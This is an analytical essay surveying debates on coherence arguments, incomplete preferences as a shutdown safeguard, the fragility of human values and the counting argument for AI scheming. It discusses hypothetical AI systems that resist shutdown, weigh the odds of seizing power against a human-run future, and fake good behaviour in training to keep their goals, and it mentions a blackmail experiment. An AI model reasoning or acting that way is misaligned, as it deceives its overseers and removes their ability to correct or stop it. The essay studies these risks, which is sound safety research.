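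Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference between options: being indifferent and having a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. A small improvement to one option tells them apart. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness can seem obvious if we overlook this distinction and assume that an agent who has to choose, but prefers neither option, must be indifferent.

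No utility function fits the second person if we read each lack of preference as a tie. The egg and the egg with a dollar would both have to score the same as the album, and therefore the same as each other, but the person prefers the egg with the dollar.

### The trade and the rule

Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and knows that someone will offer it B for A, and then A-minus for B. Since it has no preference between the options in either trade, it may accept both and end up with the egg alone, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

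This differs from the circle of fruit, where the agent preferred every trade it made. Here it could have refused either trade without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore suggests a rule that the agent should never take an option worse than one it has turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, the rule forbids A-minus, so it keeps the album. It still has no preference between the album and the egg alone. If it were offered those two options without having turned down A, it might take either.

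The rule provably never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A for a choice between B and C. The rule would make it act against its preferences if B were worse than A, so that the rule required C, and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming would not have given up A for a choice between two worse things. An agent without that foresight may still lose out, but Thornley attributes this to its ignorance, not its preferences.

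So the money pump argument for completeness has its own unstated premise, that the agent will not follow a rule like this one. One reader wondered whether the rule just completes the agent's preferences slowly, since after turning down A the agent treats B as better than A-minus. This is partly right, because an agent that had turned down many options would have fewer free choices left, though how many were left would depend on whether similar options kept coming back.

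### Whether leaving it out was a serious mistake

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* that every theorem has assumptions and no summary in English lists them all. He also proved a small coherence theorem about an agent that has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money out of this agent, its preferences don't run in circles. He pointed out that the set-up already assumed completeness, since an agent with a price for every exchange has no gaps in its preferences.

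The two soon agreed that, mathematically, an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Shah thought leaving out the condition about preferences did little harm, and would rather people defended the assumption that AI systems will have goals at all. Thornley replied in 2024 that the omission mattered, because completeness and transitivity are a major part of what the argument is supposed to establish. He seems right, since anyone who grants both has already granted two of the four axioms.

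In another comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, wrote that critics would have to argue more compellingly against completeness. That is too much to expect of someone who only wants to show that an argument has a gap, but it is fair to expect it of anyone who, like Thornley, wants to build safe systems with incomplete preferences.

### A contract about pizza

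John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to restore the case for complete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had argued four years earlier that an agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee whose members each have a veto, and that nobody can exploit such a committee. Nate Soares then convinced him that the committee could still do better by completing its preferences.

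In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for the three toppings that matter are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a contract, signed before any offers arrive, in which John and David each give up one veto.

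Suppose John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receive one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Without the contract they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 on average to John and 2 to David. With it, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2 on average to John and 2.5 to David. But if they start with anchovy 75% of the time, the same contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. They can avoid this by randomising, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of one in three. The chance of anchovy then stays at 75%, the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni, and both are better off than without the contract.

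According to Wentworth and Lorell, a contract of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third, as with A, A-minus and B. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences until it is a utility maximiser.

Thornley replied that this works only if the agent decides on each trade without looking ahead. An agent that has mushroom, and can see that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, can accept the anchovy. It has no preference against that trade, and it won't end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. An agent that can't look ahead never finds out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Sami Petersen argued formally that incomplete preferences need not make an agent vulnerable,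 in work that *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024) lists among the replies to Wentworth. Other readers doubted that every gap comes from a committee with vetoes, or that a committee can always agree on a contract.

Wentworth and Lorell had noticed that their agent is far-sighted when it signs the contract and short-sighted when it trades. They suggested that this is realistic if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand. That is a different argument, and I think it would have been the better one to start from.

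 It predicts what training will produce, whereas the coherence argument predicted what capable agents would do for themselves.

Thornley granted that training might make completeness hard to avoid, but he pointed out that the argument now needs a premise about which opportunities the system will meet. Imagine two equally likely situations. In one, choosing B over A leads to an offer of A-plus, a slightly better A. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B-plus. An agent that chooses A with probability *p* ends up with something it could have improved on with probability

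½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

This is the same for every *p*, so committing the agent to A or B in advance gains nothing. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, always choosing B lowers the figure to 40%. Real training surely offers some opportunities more often than others, so it probably pushes towards completeness to some extent. We would need experiments to find out how strongly.

### Which utility function

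Even a proof of completeness would not show that a system is goal-directed, for a reason Shah gave in 2018. Any system perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to each action the system would take, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other action. This is true even of a robot that does nothing but twitch. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed, which together imply that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

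Shah's claim that everything maximises some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that agents with gaps maximise none, because the two claims concern different options. Shah's function scores whole histories, including the agent's own actions, and some function of that kind fits any behaviour. Thornley's agent has preferences between things like eggs and albums, and no function that scores only those things fits its preferences. If the function can score whole histories, the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of everything and so gives no reason for alarm. The conclusion is substantial if the function scores only things like eggs and albums, but the argument then needs the premises that the agent's preferences are complete and that it cares about how the world turns out, not only about which actions it performs.

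People who defend the coherence argument can give reasons for that premise. One participant in the online discussion argued that reinforcement learning usually scores systems on their outcomes, so it would weed out one that valued going round in circles. Another replied that this is a good argument for the missing premise, but that the premise does need one. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems because they would be useful. So the two sides disagree less about the premise than about what supports it, and that support comes from facts about training and demand rather than from a theorem.

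### How much goal-directedness

Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) replied to Shah that coherence still exerts a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if it guarantees nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, published the following month, agrees with Shah that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour. Grace's claim is weaker than a theorem, and its importance depends on how strong the pressure is.

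Grace took up that question in her 2022 list of counterarguments for AI Impacts. She separates utility maximisers from "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything. Since perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation, every real agent, including every human, is a pseudo-agent. She puts "weak pseudo-agents" a step below these. They make an outcome more likely but don't look for new ways to achieve it or try to become more consistent. Her example is a machine built from a vast number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably, but nothing in it would lead it to become more coherent.

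Grace also doubts that a system trying to become more coherent would always succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it starts valuing them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She guesses that such failures are rarer than successes, but she doesn't know.

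Grace argues on economic grounds that people who can't specify exactly what they want have a reason not to buy a perfect maximiser, and would do better with a system that goes most of the way towards their aims with few side effects. She imagines an AI system that works to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, and never considers manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology. This weakens the case for expecting extreme maximisers, but a system could fall well short of that extreme and still be dangerous. Grace says that humans may not be very far along the spectrum towards maximising, and are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

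### Incomplete preferences as a safety measure

More than a year after Thornley's post, the person who opened the discussion in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* complained that nobody had refuted the post and that people still used the old argument. One respondent, apparently Wentworth, disputed some of Thornley's points but conceded that no classic theorem proves that a powerful agent is an expected utility maximiser. Proving such a theorem would first require a mathematical definition of a powerful agent. The respondent also knew of no theorems about approximate coherence, which is the most that a real system could have.

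The concession need not lower anyone's estimate of the risk by much. An agent with no preference between an egg and an album could still want more of both, and take whatever it needed to get them. Thornley also accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to maximise expected utility. But the concession did widen the range of designs that seemed worth trying. Thornley suggests that researchers had overlooked incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems under control because they thought coherence arguments ruled them out.

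Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown. An agent with complete preferences that prefers neither a long run nor a short one must be exactly indifferent between them. The slightest improvement to the long run then gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and the slightest improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that a small improvement to the long run would still leave the agent without a preference. Using resources to delay shutdown would also make a run of any given length slightly worse, without getting the agent anything it preferred.

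*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies the same problem in a different model. An AI system receives a person's preferences, which it tries to satisfy, and an instruction about whether to shut down, which it can block or trigger itself. As its title indicates, the paper drops the continuity axiom as well as completeness, because non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another.

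Thorstad rejects a different premise. One of the theorems that make shutdown look so difficult assumes that an agent is indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate the shutdown button. An agent that cared about respecting people's wishes would not be indifferent, because it would mind disobeying them. It could want to carry on with a task unless someone asked it to stop, much as a considerate person does. Thorstad notes that defenders could restore the premise by assuming that the agents care little about what people want. But completeness has no bearing on how much an agent cares about that.

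*Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics working paper, reports that Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four axioms and found widespread violations. Models that generated more text to reason through a question before answering complied substantially better. This fits Grace's idea of a pressure towards coherence. It also suggests a possible problem for Thornley's proposal, since gaps that developers train into a model might disappear as its reasoning improves. But the overall improvement could come mostly from better compliance with transitivity or independence, in which case it would be little evidence about completeness.

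## How small an error in values would be fatal

Suppose an advanced AI system does maximise a utility function that scores how the world turns out. Its developers will have tried to match the function to what people value, but they probably won't have succeeded perfectly. According to the value fragility thesis, even a small mismatch would be disastrous, because a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would contain little of worth. Thorstad complains that misalignment might be as mild as caring slightly too much about green tea. Someone who accepts the thesis can reply that even misalignment that mild would be enough for disaster.

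### Yudkowsky's argument written out

The thesis gets its name from Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009). He concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals.) He says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on the blog, so this one gives only an outline. Reconstructed, it runs:

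1. Human values have many separate parts.
2. Some of these parts are critical, meaning that a future that lacked even one of them would be worth almost nothing.
3. Valuable things come into existence only because a goal system that values them acts to create them.
4. A mind that lacks a critical part will not acquire it just by being intelligent or successful.
5. A goal system without detailed, reliable inheritance from human values will lack a critical part.
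6. Therefore, unless a goal system with such inheritance shapes the future, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

Yudkowsky argues for the first four premises, at least briefly. The fifth is unstated.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with three examples. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay one highly optimised experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they corresponded to anything, might feel forever that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that more than one part of human value is critical, not that every part is. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list.

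Some people disagree that these futures would be worthless. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with the best experience repeated over and over, or with people living happily in a simulation. This part of the dispute is about ethics, so no experiment with AI systems could settle it.

One objection to the fourth premise is that any successful mind would need something like boredom, because exploring is useful. Yudkowsky answers that a maximiser needs only limited exploration, and that once it has searched enough, it does best by repeating the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

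In a review of the debate, Alex Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorem, pointed out a small gap in the third premise. A future that nobody optimises for human values might still turn out fairly well as a by-product of something else. Turner fills the gap by claiming that even a decent world by human standards uses resources that could serve other purposes, and that most purposes are better served by using those resources differently.

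### From a missing value to a slightly wrong one

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a value completely, but his conclusion also covers a system that has every human value and gives some of them slightly too much weight. The fifth premise has to connect the examples to that conclusion, and the examples don't support it. *In Praise of Boredom* gives a reason to doubt the premise. Yudkowsky writes that if aliens had evolved just three or so particular qualities, we might want to be friends with them, although such aliens would have inherited nothing from us and would lack most of the detail of human values.

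Katja Grace raised this objection in 2019. She thought that the usual examples came from imagining a person who writes down a definition of human value and leaves out something like consciousness, much as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. Machine learning makes different mistakes. A system that has learned from many faces has an imperfect idea of a face, but what it produces usually looks very much like one. She guessed that values learned this way would be much closer to ours, in their effects on the universe, than values somebody had written down.

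Yudkowsky has made the stronger claim elsewhere. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. This claim does concern small errors, but in the quoted passage he asserts it without arguing for it.

The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a general argument is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it). Suppose a slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the right one across familiar situations. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of possibilities, where the two may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, we can't infer anything about how good an outcome is from the fact that the wrong function ranks it highest. We should expect it to be about as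 good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little. Carlsmith notes that the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose there is one unit of resources to divide between two things that people value, say novelty and comfort. Novelty gets a share *x* and comfort gets 1 − *x*. Let the human value of a division be

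*V* = 2√(*x*(1 − *x*))

This is 1 for an even split and 0 if either novelty or comfort gets nothing, so both are critical in Yudkowsky's sense. Now suppose an AI system chooses the division, using a utility function that gives novelty a weight of *a* and comfort a weight of 1 − *a*. The correct value of *a* is 0.5.

If the system maximises the product *x*ᵃ(1 − *x*)¹⁻ᵃ, it chooses *x* = *a*, so a small error in the weight moves the division only slightly. If it maximises the sum *ax* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *x*), each extra unit of novelty is worth *a* however much there is already, so the system gives everything to novelty as soon as *a* is above 0.5. A system that maximises *a*√*x* + (1 − *a*)√(1 − *x*) falls between these two. Each extra unit of either thing is worth less to it than the last, but a division with none of one thing still has some value to it. The table shows the human value of the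 division each system chooses.

| Weight on novelty (*a*) | Product | Sum of square roots | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's examples belong in the bottom row, where the system gives comfort no weight and every version is a disaster. In the row for 0.6, the weight is noticeably wrong, but the product version loses only 2% of the value. The plain-sum version loses everything at 0.51, even though it gives comfort almost as much weight as novelty. Its serious mistake is treating the two as interchangeable, so that enough novelty makes up for having no comfort.

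The fifth premise is therefore true of only some slight errors. Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes that the errors left after training will be the dangerous kind, while Grace's guess amounts to assuming the opposite.

The harm from an error also depends on the shape of human value. If we replaced *V* with (√*x* + √(1 − *x*))/√2, which is also 1 for an even split, a world with all novelty and no comfort would still be worth 0.71. Yudkowsky's second premise is that at least some human values are not like this.

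### Which errors, and what happens next

Turner's main complaint about the debate was that people asked whether value is fragile as if the question had a single answer. He described fragility as a measure of sensitivity, or how much the value of the outcome changes when something at the start changes. It therefore has no definite meaning until one states which changes are allowed and what happens afterwards (the dynamics).

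Suppose people can stop the plain-sum system in the example from moving the division more than 0.1 from an even split. With *a* at 0.51, it then chooses *x* = 0.6, and the outcome is worth 0.98 instead of 0. The system's values are as wrong as before, and only the dynamics have changed. Turner similarly contrasted a full maximiser, which always takes the best option, with a quantilizer, which picks at random from among the better ones.

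He thought many of the people discussing Grace's post disagreed about the dynamics without noticing. Two people could agree completely about how far AI systems' values would be from ours and still disagree about whether value is fragile. The one who expects a single maximiser to take over suddenly will say it is, while the one who expects many limited systems, with people correcting them along the way, will say it isn't.

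Grace had made a similar point. She wrote that if an AI system doesn't take over suddenly, what matters is how fast people can correct its values compared with how fast its influence grows. She added that the world is already full of companies and political processes whose aims don't match broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep them roughly in line. One reader replied that this works because existing actors have roughly similar amounts of power, and that it might stop working if one became more powerful than most of the others combined, even if that happened gradually.

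John Wentworth raised a different problem, which is that "slightly wrong" assumes a way of measuring distance. Two descriptions that seem almost identical to a person may be far apart in the terms an AI system uses, and we don't know which measure matters. This applies to Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes, since changing one byte of a program can have no effect or stop it from working. It also applies to the plain-sum system, which is only 0.01 away from being right when measured by its weights but a long way off when measured by how it scores an even split (0.5 instead of 1).

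In reply to Turner's review, Wentworth defended leaving the dynamics out of the question. He wanted an answer that people could reuse in many scenarios, with each scenario determining how to measure distance. In a sudden takeover, the measure would depend on which outcomes the AI system treats as similar. In an economy of companies run by AI, outcomes with similar profits might count as close. By the end of the exchange, he and Turner had more or less agreed to ask which errors leave the best reachable outcome under the wrong function close to the best under the right one. The dynamics affect the answer because they determine which outcomes are reachable.

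An error in values is provably harmless if it is small for every possible outcome. If the wrong function never differs from the right one by more than ε, maximising it leads to an outcome at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the wrong function can score the chosen outcome at most ε too high and the best outcome at most ε too low. A reader of one of Carlsmith's essays used this result to argue that the danger comes from failures of generalisation, where a function is nearly right in familiar situations and badly wrong in others, rather than from approximation as such.

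Whether machine learning produces such functions is an empirical question. One participant in the 2019 discussion suggested testing Grace's comparison with faces by finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and seeing whether it looks like a cat. The participant then quoted researchers who had tried something similar. They had adjusted an image to make parts of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, and got noise and meaningless patterns. This supports the worry about extreme optimisation, although Grace had claimed only that learned concepts are right most of the time. Rohin Shah expected systems trained on much richer data, including touch and interaction with the world, to learn roughly the same concept of a tree as people have.

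Wentworth agreed about trees but doubted that the same would hold for values. He and Shah turned out to be asking different questions. Shah wanted to predict what would probably happen. Wentworth compared himself to an engineer building the world's largest bridge, who shouldn't go ahead just because earlier bridges have stood up. For him, a system whose safety nobody can verify is useless, even if its values would probably turn out fine. So evidence that learned values are usually close to ours could change Shah's estimate of the risk without changing Wentworth's view of what research has to achieve.

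### Whether humans are fragile to each other

The extremal Goodhart argument applies to anyone's values, so Carlsmith points out that it seems to count against most people as well as most machines. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious moralists agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality might have us spend all our time singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes. Even two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure might regard each other's ideal universe as worthless.

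Defenders can reply that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith regards this as a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Still, he thinks a great many people, given complete power, would produce something far better than paperclips. If he is right, the general argument proves too much, and its defenders need a further premise explaining why differences between people are safer than differences between people and AI systems. People do have similar bodies and genes, and largely similar upbringings, but the argument as stated doesn't specify how much similarity is enough.

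In a later essay, Carlsmith defines value fragility for any two agents. If A and B have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimised very intensely for A's values will be quite poor by B's standards. He gives clear exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be delighted with a universe full of them, and someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might not object to it either. And if A cares even a little about how things go by B's standards, A may set aside enough for B to be fairly satisfied.

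The definition requires intense optimisation, and Carlsmith asks whether milder optimisation would do the same damage. It would if the AI system wanted paperclips, because even mild optimisation for paperclips produces almost nothing that people value. He thinks a better example of a slight departure from human values is a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. In ordinary circumstances it would behave much like a system with the right ideas, and the two would probably diverge radically only if pushed to extremes. He also doubts that every superintelligence would optimise that intensely. A system might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, or care mostly about the near future.

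### Many powers instead of one

Carlsmith doesn't find a very strong reason for many people's feeling that fragility is less worrying if power stays divided among many agents. Dividing power would help if one of the agents had exactly the right values, but that is unlikely. If one agent makes paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, dividing the universe among them is no better than leaving it all to one of them.

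The two-value example suggests that divided power can help when different systems neglect different things. Suppose two plain-sum systems each control half of the resources, one with *a* at 0.51 and the other with *a* at 0.49. The first puts all its resources into novelty and the second puts all its resources into comfort. The result is an even split, worth 1, although either system alone would have produced a world worth nothing. Dividing power doesn't help if both systems have *a* at 0.51, as they might if similar companies trained them on similar data, or if neither pursues anything that people value. It also doesn't help if novelty and comfort are worth something only when the same person enjoys both.

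### What fragility adds to the case for pessimism

Arguments for AI risk often rely on fragility to get from the orthogonality thesis to a prediction. Carlsmith thinks pessimists often move from saying bad goals are possible to saying they are likely by assuming that the acceptable goals are a tiny target. One can also be pessimistic without assuming this, if one thinks developers aim so badly that they would miss even a large target.

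He also separates whether an AI system would try to take over the world from what it would do with the world afterwards. Fragility bears most directly on the second question. If value is fragile, a world controlled by systems with slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless to us, which supports Carlsmith's premise about catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the AI systems would probably be only subtly misaligned is reassuring only if value isn't very fragile.

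Suppose that, by an AI system's own standards, a successful takeover is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and a future run by people is worth *h*. If we ignore any objection it has to the methods, it does better by trying when its chance of success is greater than *h*. If success is practically certain, it will try even when *h* is 0.99, to gain the last 1%, so the fragility of value makes no difference to whether it tries. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning could apply to a system with excellent values, unless it disliked the idea of taking over.

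If success is far from certain, the system's choice depends heavily on *h*. A system that would be 99% satisfied with a human future shouldn't gamble on a 50% chance of success. But the system's values may be as fragile as human values. If people with advanced technology would also optimise the future intensely for their own values, a system with slightly different values might put *h* at only 0.02, and then even a 3% chance of success would be worth taking. This argument needs the extra premise that the human future would be extreme too. Carlsmith suggests that people could also raise *h* deliberately, by credibly committing to share power with AI systems or to treat them well.

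### What language models show about the old arguments

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models' sensible answers to moral questions should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, somewhat more optimistic. He distinguished three things: a machine that understands human values, a usable function for judging how good any outcome is, and a machine that cares about maximising that function. He argued that the institute's researchers had said such a function would be hard to obtain, yet people could ask GPT-4, then the leading model, whether an outcome was good and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. He accepted that the researchers had never thought understanding would be the hard part, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

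He had some evidence for this reading. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said part of the problem was that the objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

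Commenters replied that the difficulty had always been getting a system to care about human values. One commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, apparently Yudkowsky, denied having thought at any time since 1996 that superintelligences would find it hard to model reality accurately. Soares cited the abstract of his own paper, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He also recalled predicting, a year or more before GPT-4, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so their success hadn't surprised him.

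Soares's second answer is more relevant to fragility. He wrote that giving sensible answers to moral dilemmas is different from identifying something that stays good when a superintelligence optimises for it. Small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could grow into large differences in the final result. Barnett objected that this standard was higher than the one in the institute's older essays, which seemed to ask only for the judgements an ordinary person would make. Another reader suggested that Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while the institute's researchers used it to mean what people would want after ideal reflection.

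Much of this dispute is about what people once claimed, and each side is partly right about that. The institute's 2017 research agenda called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. That supports Barnett. But it also said that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them, and it proposed that systems learn values from data, much as they learn to recognise cats.

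Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether a model's moral judgements would stay reliable if a powerful system searched for whatever the model rated most highly. Good answers about familiar cases don't settle this, because people on both sides of the fragility debate expect right and slightly wrong values to agree on those cases. The second is whether models act on the values they describe. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, allows that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the natural way. The blackmail experiment with Claude 4 is some evidence against his view.

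Winning the historical argument would probably not have changed many estimates of the risk. Barnett himself wrote that the researchers' present arguments matter far more than whether they were mistaken ten years earlier. Soares thought that choosing something worth optimising for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that the best approach was probably indirect, with the system aiming at whatever careful people would conclude. He said he usually brought up fragility because it was the easiest first step for a new audience. Convincing him that human values are robust would therefore have removed only a small part of his case.

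## The argument that most possible goals lead to scheming

Barnett found it plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour would carry over to new situations, but it might not if a model behaves well only as a means to something else. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the case that worries him most, in which a system performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. He calls such a system a schemer. A schemer would also behave well on tests of its motives, so developers might never discover that it was scheming.

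### What scheming requires

Carlsmith assumes that the model is goal-directed, meaning that it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. He admits that this assumption isn't innocuous. A goal-directed model then has to meet three conditions to be a schemer:

1. It knows that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works (situational awareness).
2. It cares about what happens after the episode, which is roughly the period whose outcomes training pushes it to care about.
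3. It believes that getting a high reward now will serve this longer-term goal, because it or other AI systems will have more power later.

Suppose a company trains a model to run a shop and scores it on each week's profit. If training doesn't pressure the model to optimize for anything after that week, the episode is one week long. The model would meet the second condition if it wanted the shop to dominate the town in ten years, but not if it only wanted a profitable week.

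Carlsmith expects advanced systems that do real work on the internet to become situationally aware by default, because knowledge of their situation is useful and easy to acquire. He is less sure that they will develop long-term goals. Goals may have no time limit unless something in training supplies one, but until a model understands its situation, training will penalise any long-term goal that leads it to give up reward now.

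The third condition usually rests on goal-guarding, in which the model performs well so that training will leave its goals alone. Goal-guarding has to work, and protecting its goals has to lead to enough power later to justify the effort. Carlsmith doubts both parts. Training keeps adjusting a model that already performs well, and the adjustments may change its goals. Katja Grace suggested to him that a schemer's goals might drift, since a schemer that wants paperclips behaves the same in training as one that wants staples. And a model with modest ambitions, or a poor chance of escaping human control, might do better to pursue its goal immediately.

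Some other accounts of scheming don't need goal-guarding. For instance, a model might care about its own survival even if its other values change. But then only models with that particular kind of goal would scheme, and the argument below requires that very many goals lead to scheming.

### Four steps, and a weaker version

Imagine that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during the episode. A model could do well because it wants coins, because it wants something that nearly always goes with coins, or because it wants the reward itself. It could also be a schemer. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in four steps, which in slightly different words are:

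1. Models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to get a high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of long-term goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, provided that scheming is a good strategy for achieving them.
3. In this sense, more of the possible models that get a high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

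Carlsmith's argument improves on a cruder one, that most possible goals are bad and so training will probably produce a bad one. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars. Carlsmith's version allows for some of the power of training by counting only models that get a high reward. It still needs a premise to get from the claim that more of those models are schemers to the conclusion that we should expect training to produce a schemer.

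Carlsmith calls the argument that takes this step directly the strict counting argument, and he doesn't endorse it. It treats training as equally likely to produce any of the models that do well, although schemers differ from other models in ways that might affect the outcome. He compares this to predicting where a man called Bob will eat. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may well choose a Mexican restaurant if he prefers Mexican food. If we don't know what Bob likes, we might be inclined to give each cuisine a similar probability regardless of the number of restaurants, though Carlsmith says the number still doesn't seem entirely irrelevant.

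The version that persuades Carlsmith is the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good account of why training won't produce one. The argument depends on the number of goals, but only loosely. Carlsmith wouldn't make the same argument about a model that performs well because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, since hardly any goals work that way. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal.

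He also explains how the argument could fail. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of training can at least halve the number of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. So if training works against schemers even slightly, it could quickly outweigh an enormous difference in numbers.

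Carlsmith's overall credence in scheming is about 25%, which he says is a gut estimate. It assumes that developers use the standard methods of 2023 to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability on long and varied real-world tasks. The model counts as scheming if it performs well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. Scheming seems worryingly common to him when he considers the range of possible goals, but when he imagines a particular model getting a high reward, "it's doing this to get power later" sounds like a rather specific explanation.

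### The same argument about memorising

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody. A neural network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific on problems it hasn't seen, while one that has merely memorised its training examples can do almost anything on new problems. So there are "more" networks that memorise, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

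Belrose and Pope illustrate it with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the functions that fit all 992 examples outnumber those that also add other pairs correctly by a factor too large for ordinary software to compute, yet the network generalised. They also say that larger networks usually generalise better than small ones, even though they can represent more of the bad functions.

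Networks generalise even though they are capable of fitting their training data without doing so. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that scored nearly perfectly on the training examples but no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were usually close to those of the networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow does not produce them.

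This convincingly refutes the strict argument. If we gave every function the same probability, no amount of training data would help us predict the answer to the next problem, because each of the 19,999 possible answers would still be equally common among the functions that fit the data so far. Anyone who has used a neural network knows that training data does help predict answers to new problems.

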